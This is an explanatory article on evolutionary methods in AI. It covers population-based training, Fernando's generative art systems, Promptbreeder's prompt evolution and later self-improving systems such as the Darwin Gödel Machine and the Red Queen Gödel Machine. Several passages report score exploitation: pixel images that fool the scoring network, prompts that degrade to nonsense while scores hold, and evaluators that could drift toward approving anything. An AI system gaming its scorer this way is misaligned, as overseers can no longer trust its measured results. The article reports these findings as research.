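Developers of language models had made little use of the method until recently. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a language model as a population, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The population did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget on all four benchmarks, which covered reasoning and software tool use. When the researchers deliberately started one of these tasks with poor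 settings, the population kept improving while the independent runs lost their early gains. Xu and colleagues had to make replacement rarer than in the 2017 method, because short tests of a language model give noisy scores and frequent copying would make the population too uniform.

Population-based training is close to Lamarckian evolution, since a copied network keeps what the original has learned. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) instead tried an idea James Mark Baldwin proposed in the 1890s, that learning could guide evolution even if nobody inherits what their parents learned. Animals that quickly learn a useful skill leave more offspring, so selection gradually favours genes that make the skill easier to learn. In 2015, Szathmáry and two co-authors had questioned how far this effect speeds up evolution, after re-examining a well-known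 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan.

In Fernando's version, offspring inherit their parents' starting weights and learning settings, with mutations, but not the weights their parents learned. One task was to fit a sine wave using ten points and five steps of gradient descent. The evolved network produced a sine wave before it had learned anything, then adjusted it to fit the points. It was about as accurate as MAML, an influential method that finds good starting weights by gradient descent. MAML needed less data in simple cases, but it can't easily handle learning settings that have no gradient.

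The researchers also trained a simulated cheetah to run forwards and backwards in alternate episodes. Baldwinian networks, which returned to their inherited weights each time, learned to do both, while Lamarckian networks learned only to run backwards. When the cheetah had to run a little faster in each episode, the Lamarckian networks did better, because the weights from one episode were a good start for the next. Fernando and colleagues concluded that Baldwinian inheritance suits varied or fast-changing tasks and Lamarckian inheritance suits narrow ones. The direction test included only two runs of each method, but the conclusion fits an earlier result in *Convolution by Evolution*, where Lamarckian inheritance worked best for reproducing one unchanging image.

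### Artificial artists

Fernando also makes prints and oil paintings. His HowTheLightGetsIn biography mentions a blog about creating "artificial artists, or tools that facilitate his artistic endeavors". These aims are quite different, because the person using a tool still has to supply the idea. The two art systems he has published with DeepMind colleagues are closer to tools.

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (2021), Fernando, Eslami and colleagues evolved pictures to match a phrase typed by the user. The evolving units are small neural networks that draw strokes and group them into objects, so a mutation can move or repeat a whole object. A separate network, trained on 1.8 billion captioned images from the internet, scores how well each picture matches the phrase, and this score serves as the picture's fitness. After 100,000 pairwise contests, the system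 could produce recognisable apples, tigers and flocks of birds. The phrase "Jungle in the Tiger" produced noticeably different pictures on each run.

When the researchers evolved individual pixels, they got images that scored well but, to a person, looked nothing like what the phrase described. They made such images harder to produce by randomly distorting each picture before scoring it. They also noticed that most of the "self-portraits" showed white men.

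Fernando and colleagues thought the system could find new styles of drawing but not new kinds of representation, such as the map, because its scores came from existing pictures and captions. They argued that to invent new kinds of representation, a system would have to learn from how people or other agents respond to its images. They also thought a fully automatic artist would need a motive to express something, and some of them believed an algorithm could eventually supply one. Fernando said his own part was to provide the program and the phrase, "and then to select, and to be disappointed most of the time".

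The second system, *CLIP-CLOP* (Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues, 2022, with Fernando as a co-author), makes collages. The artist chooses a set of image fragments and describes the picture in words. Gradient descent then moves, rotates and recolours the fragments to make the collage better match the description. It can't exchange one fragment for another, so the program keeps between two and ten collages and holds a tournament after every 100 steps, in which a mutation may swap a fragment. The researchers used the system to make bulls out of leaves and faces out of fruit, but did not test whether artists found it useful.

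Google DeepMind's code page for both systems, *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, describes the original evolutionary program as more general but much slower than a later gradient-based version. CLIP-CLOP combines the two approaches and gets some of the benefits of each. It also gives artists more control, since they can stop the program, rearrange the fragments by hand and let it continue. Mirowski and colleagues deliberately left the choice of fragments to people, and wrote that they preferred interactive systems to fully automated ones.

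## Promptbreeder and self-improving AI

In the art systems, a person still made the final choice. With Promptbreeder, Fernando applied a similar search to prompts, the instructions people give language models, and left the person out. Prompts can make a large difference to a model's answers. For example, when "Let's think step by step" is added to a maths question, many models write out their working first and get more answers right. Researchers had found most such phrases by trial and error.

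An earlier program, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), had a language model propose prompts and kept the best, but its developers found that quality levelled off after about three rounds. In *Promptbreeder* (2023), Fernando, Banarse and colleagues tried to keep the search going by using a varied population of prompts and many ways of changing them. They also suggested that a prompt can be seen as a language model's program. On this view, a model that rewrites its own prompts is changing its own program, without the computation needed to change its weights.

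### How it works

A task-prompt, P, is text that the model receives along with a question. A mutation-prompt, M, is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." Promptbreeder joins the two and gives them to the model, whose output is the new task-prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

LLM stands for the large language model, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. The model can rewrite the mutation-prompt in the same way, under a hyper-mutation prompt, H:

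M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is the sentence "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" and never changes.

A unit of evolution in Promptbreeder usually consists of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model generates its working from a question and the first task-prompt, then generates a final answer from that working and the second task-prompt. The unit's fitness is the share of 100 randomly chosen training questions that the model answers correctly. A winning unit passes on its mutation-prompt along with its task-prompts. This makes it similar to the units Fernando speculated about in 2008, which would encode the mechanism of their own copying.

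One of the test sets was GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems. The researchers gave Promptbreeder a one-line description of the task: "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral." A single prompt might then go through a round as follows (the scores and the rewritten prompt are invented):

1. The program adds a random mutation-prompt and a random "thinking style" to the description, and the model turns them into a first task-prompt. The researchers supplied 56 mutation-prompts and 39 thinking styles, which are general tips for solving problems. One task-prompt made this way told the model to break the problem into smaller parts.
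2. The program tests the unit on 100 questions. In one of them, Josh makes 12 bracelets, spends $1 on supplies for each and sells them for $1.50 each. He buys a box of cookies and has $3 left. His profit was $6, so the cookies cost $3. Suppose the unit gets 70 questions right and a randomly chosen rival gets 62.
3. The program overwrites the rival with a copy of the winner and changes the copy. If the mutation-prompt asks for an explanation suitable for a child, the model might return "Read the story slowly, write down each amount of money, then work out the answer."
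4. The original winner stays in the population. The changed copy has to prove itself on a new set of 100 questions the next time the program picks it.

This is Harvey's tournament with sentences in place of binary digits. Applying the unit's own mutation-prompt, as in the third step, is one of nine operators for changing a copy. The program normally chooses among them at random, and they fall into five classes:

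- Direct mutation produces a task-prompt from one parent or from none. In the version without a parent, the program follows the task description with "A list of 100 hints:" and keeps the first hint the model writes.
- Estimation-of-distribution mutation shows the model a list of the population's task-prompts, without near-duplicates, and asks it to continue the list. One version lists them from worst to best but tells the model the opposite, because otherwise the model tends to imitate the last entry too closely.
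- Hypermutation changes the mutation-prompt, for instance by applying H to it, and immediately uses the result to rewrite the task-prompt.
- Lamarckian mutation starts from working that led to a correct answer. The program tells the model that a friend produced this working by following an instruction, and asks what the instruction was.
- Crossover and context shuffling mix existing material. In crossover, a unit has a 10% chance of receiving a task-prompt from another unit, usually a fit one. Shuffling changes the worked examples that some units carry as well.

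The researchers typically evolved 50 units for 20 to 30 generations and paired off the whole population in each generation. Each generation therefore needed 50 fitness tests, each with 100 questions and two calls to the model per question, or 10,000 calls in total. A whole run would take roughly 200,000 to 300,000 calls, an estimate from these settings rather than a figure from the paper. Rewriting the prompts adds few calls, since only 25 units per generation need it. The search takes a lot of computation, but the user runs it only once and can then reuse the winning prompt.

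### Results

The experiments used PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model that newer models have since surpassed. The table compares Promptbreeder with the best version of Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written prompt that tells the model to make a plan and carry it out. Plan-and-Solve's developers had tested it on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and Fernando and colleagues retested it on PaLM 2-L. The figures are percentages of correct answers, without worked examples in the prompt.

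| Test | Plan-and-Solve, text-davinci-003 | Plan-and-Solve, PaLM 2-L | Promptbreeder, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 59.3 | 60.5 | 83.9 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 46.0 | 39.4 | 62.2 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 65.4 | 50.1 | 71.8 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 92.2 | 74.4 | 87.8 |

OPRO, which other DeepMind researchers developed at the same time, came closer to Promptbreeder's score on GSM8K. OPRO also uses a language model to rewrite prompts, but under a single fixed instruction. Its best prompt, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% with PaLM 2-L. Promptbreeder scored 3.7 points higher, a difference of about 49 of the 1,319 test questions.

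Promptbreeder's best prompt on GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark, and the second task-prompt was empty. PaLM 2-L had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so the word may have helped because worked answers often follow such a heading. The prompt is probably better evidence about PaLM 2-L than about how to solve maths problems, and it might not help another model.

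On AddSub, Promptbreeder did much better than Plan-and-Solve when both used PaLM 2-L, but did not match the 92.2% that Plan-and-Solve had reached with text-davinci-003. The choice of model may explain much of the shortfall, since Plan-and-Solve scored almost 18 points lower with PaLM 2-L. Evolving worked examples along with the prompts didn't help, and that version scored 87.1%.

Promptbreeder evolved its longest prompts for a test on recognising hate speech. They were two detailed lists of criteria, which together scored 89%, compared with 80% for the hand-written prompt "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". It also matched or beat APE's published scores on 21 of 24 short language tasks, though APE had used a different model. On one of the other three, rewriting sentences in a formal style, Promptbreeder scored 7% and APE 70%.

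### Did it learn to improve?

Promptbreeder is designed to improve both prompts and the way it improves them. To test the self-referential parts, the researchers removed them one at a time in smaller runs, with 10 units and 200 fitness tests. Removing any of them usually slowed progress. The biggest loss came from starting every unit with the bare task description instead of varied rewritings of it. The one exception was on GSM8K, where giving every unit the same first mutation-prompt worked better than drawing them at random.

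In another test, Fernando and colleagues made the hate-speech task harder by describing it only as "Solve the Problem". The full system still scored 81.6%. Without the Lamarckian operator, which can infer the task from correct answers, it scored 64.6%. With that operator but none of the other self-referential parts, it scored 68.7%.

These results show that varied starting points and operators help. They are weaker evidence that Promptbreeder became better at rewriting prompts during a run. On GSM8K, the most successful operator wrote a new mutation-prompt from the task description and a thinking style, and its offspring were fitter than their parents 42% of the time. But this operator ignores the unit's inherited mutation-prompt, so it can't build on earlier improvements. Applying H to the inherited mutation-prompt can build on them, and it succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 12% for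 direct mutation. These rates also depend on how good the parents were, since a poor prompt is easier to improve.

The best mutation-prompt from that run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which improved a task-prompt 24% of the time. It differs by one letter from H, the sentence the researchers had written themselves. Another of the top four is almost identical to a mutation-prompt on their starting list. A more direct test would compare mutation-prompts from the beginning and end of a run on the same task-prompts.

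### The fixed score

Fernando and colleagues acknowledged how far Promptbreeder falls short of human thought. Its prompting procedure is fixed, so it can reword the two task-prompts but can't add a third or use one only when the first answer looks wrong. They also pointed out that it generates new ways of making variants but not new ways of judging them. A person has to provide the questions and the correct answers.

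The researchers described two problems that can arise when a model keeps prompting itself. The process can drift away from the task, or it can get stuck in what they called an attractor, where it keeps returning to much the same text. They saw both when they fed a model's output straight back to it with no other context, and found that more random sampling made it easier to escape an attractor. In Promptbreeder, the outside score limits this drift. When a population still got stuck on a mediocre solution, remedies included putting random characters in front of a prompt before the model rewrote it, or lowering the fitness of prompts that resembled others.

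However, selection preserves only the parts of a unit that affect its score. In runs where units also carried worked examples, the score depended mostly on the examples, and the task-prompts often turned into nonsense. One unit evolved on AddSub had "The mutant" as its first task-prompt and "mutant" as its second.

The fixed score matters for any claim of self-improvement because it defines what counts as an improvement. Once the units answer every training question correctly, they all get the same score, so selection can no longer favour the better ones. Promptbreeder's score also measures performance on tasks such as maths or hate-speech detection, not skill at rewriting prompts, so a mutation-prompt can survive just because it shares a unit with good task-prompts, including ones it had no part in producing. The language model that rewrites the prompts does not improve, even if the prompts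 get much better at maths.

### From prompts to programs

Later systems have dealt with some of these limits, though Fernando is not an author of any of those described here. GEPA, a 2025 method for evolving prompts, gives the language model a score and a record of what went wrong in an attempt, such as an error message, which the model uses to revise the prompt. GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on only some of the examples, which helps preserve variety. The GEPA paper reports that the method outperformed a reinforcement-learning method while using as few as one thirty-fifth as many trial runs.

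AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs. Language models propose changes to the code, and automatic tests score the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method for such matrices, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions it gives its language models, much as Promptbreeder evolves mutation-prompts, but this close resemblance doesn't show that AlphaEvolve was based on Promptbreeder.

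The link to the Darwin Gödel Machine is better documented, because *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) cites Fernando's work among its inspirations. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. They started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, an agent studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. Every copy that can still edit code goes into an archive. Agents that score well and have produced few copies are more likely to be chosen for the next round, but even a weak one has some chance.

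After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The language models stayed the same, so the gains came from changes such as better editing tools. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, which suggests the later agents had become better at modifying code. This is stronger evidence of self-improvement than Promptbreeder's, because the tests measure coding, the same skill the system uses to change itself. But Zhang and colleagues chose the tests, and the agents could not alter the rules for choosing parents.

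### Evolving the judge

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues set out to evolve the evaluators as well. They posted the paper in June 2026 and later revised it. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do. Alex Iacob said in *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article about the project from July 2026, that a self-improving system "can only get as good as the test that scores it".

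Their system divides the search into periods. A single AI evaluator scores all the agents within each period, so that the scores stay comparable. Meanwhile, other evaluators evolve and are tested separately, for example on predicting whether human reviewers accepted a set of scientific papers. If one of them beats the current evaluator at the end of the period, it becomes the new evaluator. The program then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they measured something different.

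On a coding benchmark that already had reliable tests, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the pass rate from 75.0% to 82.1%. The method can also evolve agents for tasks that lack reliable tests, such as writing scientific papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best writing agent the system found, compared with 21.8% for one evolved with a fixed evaluator.

One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen system itself. Without that reviewer, the figures are about 44% and 26%, so the advantage doesn't depend on it. But the reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer ranged from 5% to 86%. No human reviewed the papers, so it is hard to say how good they were.

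The results for mathematical proofs are less convincing. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system for the same kind of problem. The uncertainty in each average is about 0.4, and the lead disappears without the Red Queen system's own grader. The evolved prover also earned full marks less often.

Evolving the evaluators seems to have corrected a bias toward AI-written papers. A reviewer evolved in the ordinary way accepted these papers up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues took AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate overall.

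Part of the evaluation is still fixed, but the fixed test now applies to the evaluators rather than the agents. The evaluators have to agree with human decisions or other trusted answers, which the researchers chose in advance. This is a sensible safeguard, because evaluators that set their own standards could drift towards approving anything.

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that more accurate evaluators won't be enough for open-ended AI. They describe a "verifier gap", the difficulty of judging a new idea by standards that existed before it. Entropy, for example, proved useful through later theories and technologies, and no test on existing problems could have measured that value in advance. They suggest that AI systems may need to keep some apparently useless ideas long enough to discover their uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does this to a small extent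 by keeping agents with poor scores as possible ancestors of better ones.

However, AI can sometimes keep improving even when the way of judging it is fixed. GSM8K has a limited number of questions, but a program that checks proofs can go on checking harder theorems indefinitely. AlphaEvolve could find a better algorithm than any known because its tests didn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand. Cao and Yang accept that AI has advanced fastest in fields where checks are automatic and take few resources. Their objection applies mainly to new concepts and questions, where people disagree about what counts as success.

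### Fernando's public views

Fernando's most direct published statement on self-improving AI is the conclusion of the Promptbreeder paper, which he wrote with four colleagues. They looked forward to "an exciting future" in which increasingly open-ended systems improve themselves through language instead of changes to their weights, and expected the approach to work better as language models became larger and more capable. They also suggested that thought might be a kind of open-ended self-prompting that can reorganise itself. They wrote that human experience suggests several overlapping selection processes at different levels, and thinking in images and intonation as well as words. This is close to Darwinian neurodynamics, but the paper offers it as one interpretation of thought and does not test it.

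The Promptbreeder paper proposed two ways to go beyond the system's fixed score. A language model could judge a whole chain of reasoning, or prompts could compete in a debate, so that each prompt's success would depend on its opponents. The second idea has something in common with the Red Queen work, since the standard rises as the competitors improve.

Fernando's profile for HowTheLightGetsIn mentions a particular interest in open-ended evolution, but not where he thinks it might lead. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Speakers* lists him for the 2023 London festival without naming a session. Its *Debates* does not list him, although it lists Szathmáry for a discussion of the origin of life and Timothy Nguyen, another DeepMind researcher, for "The AI Apocalypse". Fernando may have given a talk or joined a session added later. No public statement by him on AI safety or governance has been found.
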